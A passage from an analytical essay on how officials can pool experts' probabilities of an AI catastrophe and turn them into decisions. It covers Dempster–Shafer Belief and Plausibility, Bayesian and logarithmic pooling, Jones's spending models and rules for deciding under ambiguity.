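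A defensible seed set would therefore include, besides benchmarks, questions about how often safeguards fail, how quickly developers repair them, how many serious incidents occur and how governments respond, since the experts disagree about these links as well as about capabilities. Some questions should cover technologies that developed more slowly than their specialists expected, such as carbon capture in the tournament, because otherwise the test mostly rewards people who expect rapid change. The analyst should use results that nobody has published yet, and should announce the questions, the power and the cut-off before seeing any scores. A dozen questions would be a small set, and Colson and Cooke found that weights based on small sets were volatile.

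Even then, the experts would be giving a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't, and no seed question would closely resemble it. The Montserrat scientists dealt with a similar problem by separately estimating the steps between an eruption and a death. An official could do the same for AI, using performance weights for measurable steps such as the time developers take to repair a broken safeguard. She would need another basis for estimating the step from a failed safeguard to mass deaths.

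## The 2026 proposal to report Belief and Plausibility instead of probability

Every method described so far uses probabilities from experts. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is a poor fit for AI catastrophe because it mixes up how strong the evidence is with how much the experts don't know. He wants officials to ask about the two separately.

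### A die with three unseen sides

In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Your uncertainty comes partly from the randomness of the roll and partly from ignorance of what is on the unseen sides. Lohn thinks ignorance is the larger part of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe.

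Belief and Plausibility are terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory lets an analyst give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of an engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that one component caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two possible causes. Splitting the remaining 70% equally would give each of them 35%, a precise figure that she has no evidence for. Dempster–Shafer theory allows her to leave the 70% undivided.

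For AI catastrophe, Lohn describes each expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). The expert's Belief in catastrophe is $C$, and its Plausibility is $C + I$, which equals $1 - N$. For the die, $C$ is 1/6, $N$ is 2/6 and $I$ is 3/6. Lohn converts these numbers to a probability with the formula $C/(C+N)$, which gives 1/3 for the die.

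He uses the formula to show that two groups could agree about the case for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project started at 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.05%. If the sceptics are also 49.95% certain there will be no catastrophe, the formula gives them 0.1%. If the concerned group is only 0.15% certain of that and ignorant about the rest, the formula gives them 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

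Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and doesn't think it describes the real groups. The concerned participants had pointed to the fate of less intelligent species, and the sceptics had pointed out that most change is slow, so their Beliefs probably differed too.

### Combining two experts

Lohn illustrates Dempster's rule, the theory's standard way of combining evidence, with a courtroom example. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, and another who is 75% reliable accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness tells the jury nothing either way. If the witnesses are independent, there is a 60% chance that both are reliable, a 20% chance that only Mustard's accuser is, a 15% chance that only Plum's accuser is, and a 5% chance that neither is. The witnesses accuse different people of the same crime, so they can't both be reliable. Dempster's rule removes that case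 and rescales the others to add up to 100%. The jury's Belief is then 50% for Mustard's guilt and 37.5% for Plum's.

Lohn applies Dempster's rule to two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of an AI catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Suppose they mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The experts then agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The other 29% is conflict, where one expert's certainty of catastrophe is combined with the other's certainty of no catastrophe. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the remaining weights by their total, 71%, so the Belief and Plausibility of catastrophe are both 3/71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule, a popular alternative, counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

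Now suppose the 85% and 80% represent ignorance. The experts' evidence doesn't conflict, because neither has any evidence against catastrophe. The chance that neither has good evidence for it is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, so both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
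| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

For two expert estimates of 15% and 20%, linear pooling gives 17.5% and logarithmic pooling gives 17.4%. Lohn's methods spread the same estimates over a much wider range, and most of the spread comes from how the analyst interprets an answer that the experts never gave. Lohn also tries a middle course, treating each expert as only 30% reliable and assigning the other 70% to ignorance. The two rules then nearly agree, with a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of just under 60%.

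The courtroom comparison is weaker than it looks, because two witnesses who accuse different people contradict each other, while two experts who answer 15% and 20% almost agree. Yet the calculated conflict between those experts is 29%, and it would rise to 32% if both had answered 20%. An official who read the conflict figure as a measure of disagreement would be badly misled.

Another drawback of Yager's rule is that, with more than two experts, the result depends on the order in which the analyst combines their estimates, so she would have to fix the order in advance. Suppose a third expert answers 40%, with the remaining 60% again counted entirely against catastrophe. Combining the 15% and 20% experts first and then adding the third gives a Belief of 12.8%. Starting with the 20% and 40% experts gives 7.8%, and combining all three at once gives 1.2%.

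### Bayes' rule and the missing prior

Lohn notes that Bayes' rule also gives 4.2% for the two experts. It gives that figure only if the prior, the probability before either expert looked at her evidence, was 50%.

In the Bayesian approach, which Peter Morris and Robert Winkler helped to develop, the official treats each expert's report as evidence and asks how far it should move her from her starting point. If the expert began at the same prior, dividing her odds by the prior odds shows how much her evidence changed them. When the experts' evidence is independent, the official multiplies these changes together and applies them to the prior. Writing $O_0$ for the prior odds and $O_1, \dots, O_n$ for the experts' odds, the combined odds are

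$$O = O_0 \times \frac{O_1}{O_0} \times \dots \times \frac{O_n}{O_0}.$$

With a prior of 50%, the prior odds are 1:1, so dividing by them changes nothing. The experts' odds of 3:17 and 1:4 multiply to 3:68, or 4.2%. With a prior of 1%, the prior odds are 1:99, so the first expert's evidence must have multiplied them by about 17 and the second's by about 25. Together they multiply the prior odds by about 432, to 4.4:1, or 81%.

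| Prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 1% | 81% |

An expert who moved from 50% to 15% has found evidence against catastrophe, and a second expert with separate evidence against it should lower the estimate further. An expert who moved from 1% to 15% has found evidence for catastrophe, so a second expert with separate evidence for it should raise the estimate. If the prior was 20%, the expert who answered 20% has learned nothing, and the official can use the other expert's 15%.

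No prior is neutral. Dividing probability equally between two outcomes gives a prior of 50%, but dividing it equally among the five outcomes in AI Impacts' 2016 question gives the worst one 20%. Someone who starts from the record of past technologies would probably choose a much lower figure. The experts may also have started from different priors, in which case the official should divide each expert's odds by that expert's prior odds before applying the result to her own prior odds.

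Extremising, which pushes a pooled estimate away from 50%, involves the same hidden assumption. One way to extremise is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of two, the example panel's logarithmic pool falls from 3.2% to 0.1%. Only odds of 1:1 stay the same, so 50% acts as the prior. If the panel members all started from 1%, their 3.2% reflects evidence for catastrophe, and an equally strong push away from that prior raises it to 9.8%. An unstated prior would therefore determine whether to take a precaution that breaks even at 8%.

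### When experts share their evidence

Multiplying the odds and Dempster's rule both also require the experts' evidence to be independent, which Daniel lists among the frequently misunderstood aspects of the theory. Ignoring this requirement does more harm as the panel grows. If the example panel's five experts were independent and each assigned all their remaining probability to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule would put the probability of catastrophe at about 1 in 25 million. If they assigned that remainder to ignorance instead, the rule would give a Belief of 49% and a Plausibility of 100%.

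Winkler developed a pooling model that allows for dependence in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, then showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They paid special attention to errors with a joint normal distribution, where the calculation is short if all the experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation $r$. If each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the average of $n$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. The average of $m$ independent estimates would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

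$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and 272 experts to 1.99, and no panel of any size is equivalent to more than two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 272 are equivalent to fewer than ten. A large panel can still show how opinion varies across a field, but its size is a poor guide to how much evidence supports its average.

A similar calculation works for a yes-or-no event if each expert's evidence is a normally distributed signal of the same quality. The official takes the geometric mean of the factors by which the experts changed their odds, raises it to the power $m$, and multiplies the prior odds by the result. For the experts at 15% and 20%, this gives:

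| Correlation | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 28% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| Close to 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The bottom row is the logarithmic pool. When the experts are all reporting the same evidence, combining their answers adds no new evidence, and the prior no longer matters because their answers already include it. Specialists on AI risk have read much the same papers, so the official has some reason to prefer an answer near the bottom row. Analysts could estimate the correlation between experts from their errors on seed questions, but experts whose errors about benchmarks are unrelated may still make the same error about catastrophe.

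Lohn recognises the problem and recommends extending the logarithmic pool to experts' triplets when two experts have read the same articles about AI risk but reached different conclusions. For his two experts at 30% reliability, this gives 5.2% certainty of catastrophe, 24.8% certainty against it and 70% ignorance, with no conflict to distribute.

Lohn's recommendation of the logarithmic pool still stands, but his explanation of why it is better than averaging contains a mistake. He says the pool is externally Bayesian, which means that pooling the experts before or after updating on new evidence gives the same result. But he describes this property as being about the order in which experts are combined, and averaging passes that test too. Suppose a third expert answers 40%. Averaging the 15% and 20% experts with her separately gives 27.5% and 30%, whose average is 28.75%. Averaging the first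 two to get 17.5%, and then averaging that with 40%, also gives 28.75%. Lohn's description would be correct if one multiplied in the third expert's report as new evidence instead of pooling it.

### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn's example of equal Beliefs depends on his conversion formula, $C/(C+N)$, which leaves ignorance out. Leaving it out makes sense for the die if the unseen sides are probably like the seen ones. It is harder to justify for AI catastrophe, where nobody knows whether the considerations experts have missed resemble the ones they have found.

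The usual alternative is the pignistic rule, which divides ignorance equally between the outcomes, so the probability of a yes-or-no event is $C + I/2$. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, must accept the property that justifies this rule. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, object that the pignistic rule is inconsistent with Dempster's rule. They prefer to calculate the probability by dividing the Plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the Plausibilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe.

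| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability by Lohn's formula | 0.1% | 25% |
| Probability by the pignistic rule | 25% | 50% |
| Probability by Cobb and Shenoy's method | 33% | 50% |

The 250-fold difference between the groups shrinks to a factor of two or less under either alternative. The figures of "0.1%" and "25%" therefore depend on accepting Lohn's formula, because the triplets contain so much ignorance.

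For a yes-or-no event, Lohn's conversion is the same as one that Cobb and Shenoy considered and set aside. They did so because it discards everything the analyst assigned to ignorance and gives no probability for someone who is completely ignorant. It also gives odd results for people who are almost completely ignorant. An expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and otherwise ignorant gets a probability of 100%, because she has no certainty against it. The pignistic rule gives her 57.5%. In a footnote, Lohn compares ignorance to a prior of 50%, which describes the pignistic rule better than his own formula.

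### Pearl's and Zadeh's objections

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, who grants that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. In the next sentence of *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Pearl adds that the available methods of combining evidence can't use this richness, and that simpler methods compete with them.

His main complaint is that Belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, when a decision usually depends on the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is, so learning which one Mary made wouldn't change his chance. But his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees it.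 His Belief would rise to 50% if he learned that the sandwich was ham, and also if he learned that it was turkey. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay for information that could make no difference. An official who did so could put off a decision until a study was finished, even though every possible result would leave her with the same probability.

Pearl also denies that the gap between Plausibility and Belief measures ignorance, although Lohn says it does. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3, and a jailer names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and we don't know how he would choose, so the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives prisoner 1's guilt a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap is zero even though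 we still don't know how the jailer chooses.

Pearl thinks the theory is most useful for interpreting what people say. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" usually expects the listener to become more confident. In Pearl's translation, support of strength $p$ multiplies the odds by $1/(1-p)$, so 20% support multiplies them by 1.25. Lohn's combined Belief of 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%, multiplies them by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. An official who started with a probability of 1% would end up at about 1.5%, so on this reading the 32% is weak evidence, even though it sounds alarming.

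Lotfi Zadeh objected to how Dempster's rule handles conflicting opinions. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through his example, in which one doctor gives meningitis 99% and a brain tumour 1%, and another gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%. The conflict between them is 99.99%. Dempster's rule discards it, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would assign the 99.99% to ignorance instead.

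The example is a weaker objection than it first appears. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, so if both are completely reliable, only the tumour is left. Multiplying their probabilities would lead to the same conclusion. The mistake is to treat the doctors as infallible. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes the remedy, which is to discount each source for unreliability before combining them. If each doctor is 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives Beliefs of 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion and 1% for the tumour. An analyst who uses the rule on AI experts therefore needs to estimate how reliable they are, and the result can depend heavily on that estimate.

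### Two extra questions

Lohn accepts much of this. He acknowledges that the various rules can give strange and conflicting results, citing Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) for the paradoxes, and he thinks no technique is always best. He also says that officials should be as sceptical of experts' Beliefs and Plausibilities as of their probabilities. The new numbers could be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probability, or more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether she is right.

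He recommends that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He thinks this would take little extra effort and would force experts to be explicit about what they don't know.

There is a good case for asking the extra questions, because they might reveal what an expert means by "20%". She may mean that the official should believe 20%, or that she has found some weak support for the idea. On Pearl's translation, the second meaning would move an official from 1% to only about 1.2%. The questions could also show that one expert's 20% rests on years of test results and another's on almost nothing, in which case new evidence should probably move the second expert more.

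The wording of the questions would need testing first. Lohn also suggests asking "How certain are you that this risk will occur?", but many experts would presumably repeat the probability they had just given. Asking about the strength of the evidence avoids this, but experts have no familiar scale for judging what 10% strength means.

The official also couldn't decide what to do from these answers alone. Suppose a precaution breaks even at a probability of 8%. In Lohn's example, Plausibility is above 8% and Belief is below it for both the sceptics and the concerned group, so the official could justify either decision by choosing which number to use. Lohn expects that high Plausibilities may motivate more aggressive policy. But a high Plausibility can simply reflect a lack of evidence against a claim, as it does for many claims that nobody has studied. Decision rules exist for ambiguity, which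 is uncertainty about which probability is right, but Lohn doesn't propose one.

An official who wants to combine the experts' answers would learn more by asking each expert what probability they started from and what evidence moved them away from it than by asking for Belief and Plausibility. The official could then see whether an estimate of 15% reflects evidence for catastrophe or against it, and whether combining two experts' estimates would count the same evidence twice.

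## Charles Jones's spending calculation: from a probability to a decision

An official can calculate a precaution's break-even probability from the size of the loss and the precaution's cost and effect. For a single precaution, this takes a few lines of algebra.

### One precaution and three pooled estimates

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 125, and a precaution costs 1 and cuts the probability of the catastrophe by a fifth. The units don't matter as long as they are the same. If the probability without the precaution is $p$, the expected loss is $125p$ without it and $1 + 100p$ with it. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when $25p$ is greater than 1, so its break-even probability is 4%. More generally, a precaution that costs $c$ and removes a fraction $f$ of the probability of a loss $L$ breaks even at

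$$p^* = \frac{c}{fL}.$$

On the example panel, the pooling rule decides the policy:

| Pooled estimate | Expected benefit of a precaution that costs 1 | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, 11.2% | 2.8 | Yes |
| Median, 5% | 1.25 | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool, 3.2% | 0.8 | No |

Three of the five experts would adopt the precaution if they accepted these costs. The official's view of how well the precaution works matters as much as the probability. If the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability doubles to 8%, and the experts' median estimate falls below it.

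### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, without counting any value for future generations.

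In the model, people spend a share $s$ of their income on reducing the risk in each of $T$ years. Extinction then either happens or doesn't. The probability of extinction is

$$\delta(s) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{Ts},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the part of it that spending could ever remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of that part that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, with both $\varphi$ and $\xi$ at one half. He considers the 1% conservative, and it is well below the AI Impacts medians. The two effectiveness figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured what a year's GDP would buy in AI safety.

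The best share of GDP to spend each year comes out at 15.8%. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |
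| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also draws ten million random combinations of inputs, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the combinations, it is best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In 65%, it is best to spend at least 1% of GDP.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's valuation of the risk. Spending that share for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, but he values eliminating all the removable risk at 0.6 years of income, and the spending would eliminate two thirds of that risk. The likely cause is a units error in the equation for the best share. The equation compares the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, with the consumption people give up over the whole decade, but counts that decade as a single year.

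One can check this with a small amount of spending. At the baseline, giving up 1% of one year's income lowers the risk of death by about 0.0035 percentage points. Jones values the life people would still have ahead of them after ten years at about 122 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.42% of a year's income, less than half its cost. With the full cost counted, the break-even risk for spending anything is

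$$\delta_0^* = \frac{1}{\varphi \times \ln\frac{1}{1-\xi} \times 122} \approx 2.4\%.$$

The published equation gives 0.24%. The next table shows how much the difference matters. It treats the example panel's pooled estimates as ten-year risks of extinction, although they are not.

| Risk over ten years | Best share by Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
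| 3.2% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 11.2% | 41% | 17% |

With the full cost counted, optimal spending is zero in the baseline and in ten of the eleven variations Jones reports. In the other variation, which gives weight to a future generation, it is still about 4.9% of GDP. His broader conclusion that large spending can be worthwhile therefore holds if the risk is near the AI researchers' medians, or if people alive today care somewhat about their successors, but not for purely selfish people who face a 1% risk. The choice of pooling method also matters more after the correction, because optimal spending is now five times as high with the linear pool as with the logarithmic pool. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

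### Whether to use the technology at all

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the more basic choice of how many years society should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. Each further year raises consumption by 10% but risks losing all future life, so society should stop when the growth rate divided by the annual risk equals the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

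For an average American, Jones puts that value at about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000. The break-even risk for starting is then 10% divided by 6, or 1.7% a year. Jones considers annual risks of 2% and 1%, which he says he made up. At 2%, society should never switch the AI on. At 1%, it should, but for how long depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same, society should run the AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a common alternative, in which the benefit of consumption has a ceiling, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

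Jones doesn't need an annual figure in his second model, where the whole risk comes at once when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and when $\gamma$ is above 1, the benefit of consumption has a ceiling.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality rate | Infinite consumption, same mortality rate |
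|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Halving mortality has such a large effect because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't diminish in value the way extra consumption does, so they can compensate for a risk of death when greater wealth can't.

The comparison depends on what would happen without the AI. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause for safety work and economic growth from sources other than AI, and finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the acceptable risks would be lower.

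### Averaging over one's own uncertainty

An official who isn't sure which probability is right can spread her belief over several. If she gives weight $w_i$ to the possibility that the risk is $p_i$, her expected loss without the precaution is

$$125\,(w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n),$$

so only the mean of her distribution matters. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should make the same decision about this precaution as someone who is sure it is 5%. This assumes that the precaution removes a fifth of the risk in either case. If it worked only when the risk was 1%, its expected benefit would fall from 1.25 to 0.125.

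The weights here belong to her own hypotheses about the risk, and the experts' answers are only evidence about those hypotheses. The mathematics shows how to act on a distribution once she has one, so it doesn't prove that she should use the linear pool to form it. She might think that the five experts are giving noisy readings of the same evidence, use the logarithmic pool to form her belief, and end up with a mean of 3.2%.

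This difference was central to an online dispute. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, such as whether safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. He then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each time picking a random respondent's answer to every step and multiplying the six together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%.

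The arithmetic mean of the same simulated forecasts was 9.65%. An official considering a precaution that breaks even at a 4% risk would adopt it based on the arithmetic mean but reject it based on the other summary. Bates had obtained a third figure, 18.7%, by multiplying together an average for each step.

He attributes the low result to the fact that a single low answer makes a product small, while a high answer can't compensate because no probability exceeds 100%. This does make most of the products small, but it doesn't lower their mean. As one reader pointed out, the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the answers are drawn independently. Bates confirmed that multiplying the arithmetic means gave 9.74%.

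Another reader objected that the simulations put a 7.6% chance on worlds where the risk was above 35%. Those worlds add at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall probability, so anyone who accepts the distribution as her own can't also hold that it is 1.6%. A third reader described a game in which you win only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so you should bet as if it were the average, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to turn down good bets.

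Bates replied that a single number leaves out what matters for strategy. He compared the problem to buying a house that has a 50% annual chance of fire if a bad electrician wired it and a 1% chance otherwise. In his view, the buyer should find out who did the wiring instead of insuring the house as if its risk were somewhere in between. That is a good reason to look for information before deciding, but a buyer who has to decide today still needs the mean risk.

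It is also doubtful whether the simulated worlds describe anything real. One respondent may be certain that the risk is 50%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. Both would answer 50%, so the simulation treats them alike. The spread in Bates's results therefore comes from disagreement between respondents, which isn't the same as an official's uncertainty about the world. The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, though Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, says the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

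### Rules for an official who will not pool

If the official finds no pooling rule convincing, she can choose an action using the whole range of the experts' estimates instead of a single probability. The table gives the expected loss from each choice at the two ends of the example panel's range. Regret is how much a choice's expected loss exceeds that of the better choice at the same probability.

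| | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with the precaution | 1.1 | 41 |
| Expected loss without it | 0.125 | 50 |
| Regret from adopting it | 0.975 | 0 |
| Regret from rejecting it | 0 | 9 |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each action by its worst expected result across the range of estimates. For both actions, the worst case is a 40% risk. At that risk, her expected loss is 41 with the precaution and 50 without, so she adopts the precaution. Under this rule, she would adopt it whenever the highest estimate was above 4%. Four experts at 0.1% and one at 40% would lead to the same decision as five experts at 40%.

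The weighted version of the rule gives weight $\alpha$ to the worst case and $1-\alpha$ to the best. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses it to model a central planner's attitude to ambiguity, because it works from a range without needing probabilities for the values inside it. In the example, the official adopts the precaution if $\alpha$ is above about 10%. Because expected loss rises linearly with the probability, the rule is equivalent to linearly pooling the two most extreme experts' estimates and ignoring the other three. The official doesn't have to weight the experts by their credibility, but she still has to choose $\alpha$.

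Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji developed a smoother kind of caution. The official assigns weights to the possible probabilities, as in the previous section, but penalises large expected losses more than in proportion. Suppose she gives 80% weight to a risk of 1% and 20% to a risk of 15%. The mean is 3.8%, so she would narrowly reject the precaution under an ordinary calculation. If she averages the squares of the expected losses, she gets 54 with the precaution and 72 without it, so she adopts the precaution. Squaring is one possible penalty, and a milder one would affect the decision less.

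Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 0.975 for adopting the precaution and 9 for rejecting it, so the official adopts it. Under this rule, the official adopts this precaution whenever the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates is above 4%, and here the midpoint is about 20%.

She can reduce her largest regret further by adopting the precaution only partly. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that a planner who follows this rule and can't tell which of two actions is better always randomises between them, or divides a population between them where possible. In the example, she would adopt the precaution with a probability of about 90%. Applying a safeguard to 90% of AI systems might achieve the same balance, but not if a single unprotected system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

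Rules of this kind appeal to officials because nobody has to assign probabilities. But *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that a few scenarios typically determine the result, so people may try to game the choice of scenarios. On the example panel, removing the experts who estimated 10% and 40% lowers the midpoint to about 2.6%, and the minimax-regret rule then rejects the precaution. The official still has to decide which estimates are credible enough to include, much the same judgment she hoped to avoid by not pooling.

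### When the precaution is dangerous too

The rules above favour the precaution because at worst it wastes 1. Many proposals for AI could have worse side effects. For instance, a delay might let a less careful developer take the lead, or concentrate control of the technology in one government.

Suppose the precaution itself adds between 0 and 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and the official's best estimate is 1 point. At a risk of 40%, the precaution removes 8 points but could add 10. Its worst-case expected loss is now 53.5, compared with 50 for doing nothing, so an official who uses the worst-case rule does nothing about the AI risk. An official who uses minimax regret also does nothing, because adopting the precaution could now cause a regret of about 13.5, even though both rules are usually thought of as cautious. An official who uses the linear pool and her best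 estimate of the side effect still adopts the precaution, since it lowers her expected loss from 14 to 13.45.

Forgone benefits can have the same effect. Suppose the precaution is refusing to use the AI. In the middle row of Jones's table of acceptable risks, if AI brings only faster growth, society should refuse it when the risk exceeds 4.9%. That means refusing under the panel's linear pool or median, and accepting under its logarithmic pool. If AI would also halve mortality, the threshold rises to 29%, and society should accept under all three. Only the expert who estimated 40% would still refuse. The comparison is rough because the panel's event is less severe than extinction. An official who leaves out the lives AI might save will set the threshold far too low.

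*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) adds that a planner can't reasonably impose caution on a citizen who is willing to take an uncertain option that would probably improve her life. That argument is strongest when the risk falls on the person who chooses it. But someone who accepts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the hope of a cure for her illness also exposes her neighbours to that risk, and they may not agree.

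### Pooling recommendations instead of probabilities

The official could also ask each expert whether to adopt the precaution, instead of asking for a probability. If they all accept her figures for its cost and effect, a majority vote of an odd number of experts always gives the same decision as the median estimate, because most of them favour the precaution exactly when the median is above 4%.

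However, a vote shows little about how strong the experts' views are. The example panel votes three to two in favour, and so would a panel whose members answered 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The linear pool of that second panel is only 3.0%, below the break-even. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) studies a decision maker who sees only how many experts recommend each action. It looks for the rule that minimises her largest possible shortfall relative to an ideal observer who knows how the recommendations relate to the truth. An official who can ask the experts for their probabilities does not need to rely on a count of recommendations.

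Calculating spending from each expert's probability and then averaging the results can also give a different answer from calculating it from their average probability. With all ten years' cost counted, recommended spending under Jones's model would be 0%, 0%, 8.3%, 15.8% and 30.4% of GDP for the panel's five members. The average is 10.9%, well below the 17% recommended for their average probability.

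A more serious problem arises when the experts disagree about values as well as facts. Suppose one adviser thinks the probability is 1% and the loss 400, and another thinks the probability is 40% and the loss 10. Each calculates that the precaution has an expected benefit of 0.8, so both reject it. But if the official averages their probabilities and their losses separately, she gets 20.5% and 205, which raises the expected benefit to 8.4. She then adopts a precaution that both advisers oppose.

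Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979, roughly, that no method that combines probabilities and values separately can always respect a unanimous preference, unless it follows a single person. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement like the advisers' "spurious unanimity" and questioned whether it deserves any respect. Each adviser thinks the other reached the right conclusion by making two large mistakes that cancel out.

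Mongin's doubt seems right for an official who consults experts on AI. The experts may know more than she does about the probability of a catastrophe and how well a safeguard works, but their expertise doesn't cover how much a death should count or how to weigh future generations. She should ask them for the facts and take the values from whoever gave her the authority to decide. If she uses her own figure of 125 for the loss, the first adviser's probability implies a benefit of 0.25 and the second's a benefit of 10, because their probabilities differ by a factor of 40 even though they agreed about the action.

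### Pascal's wager

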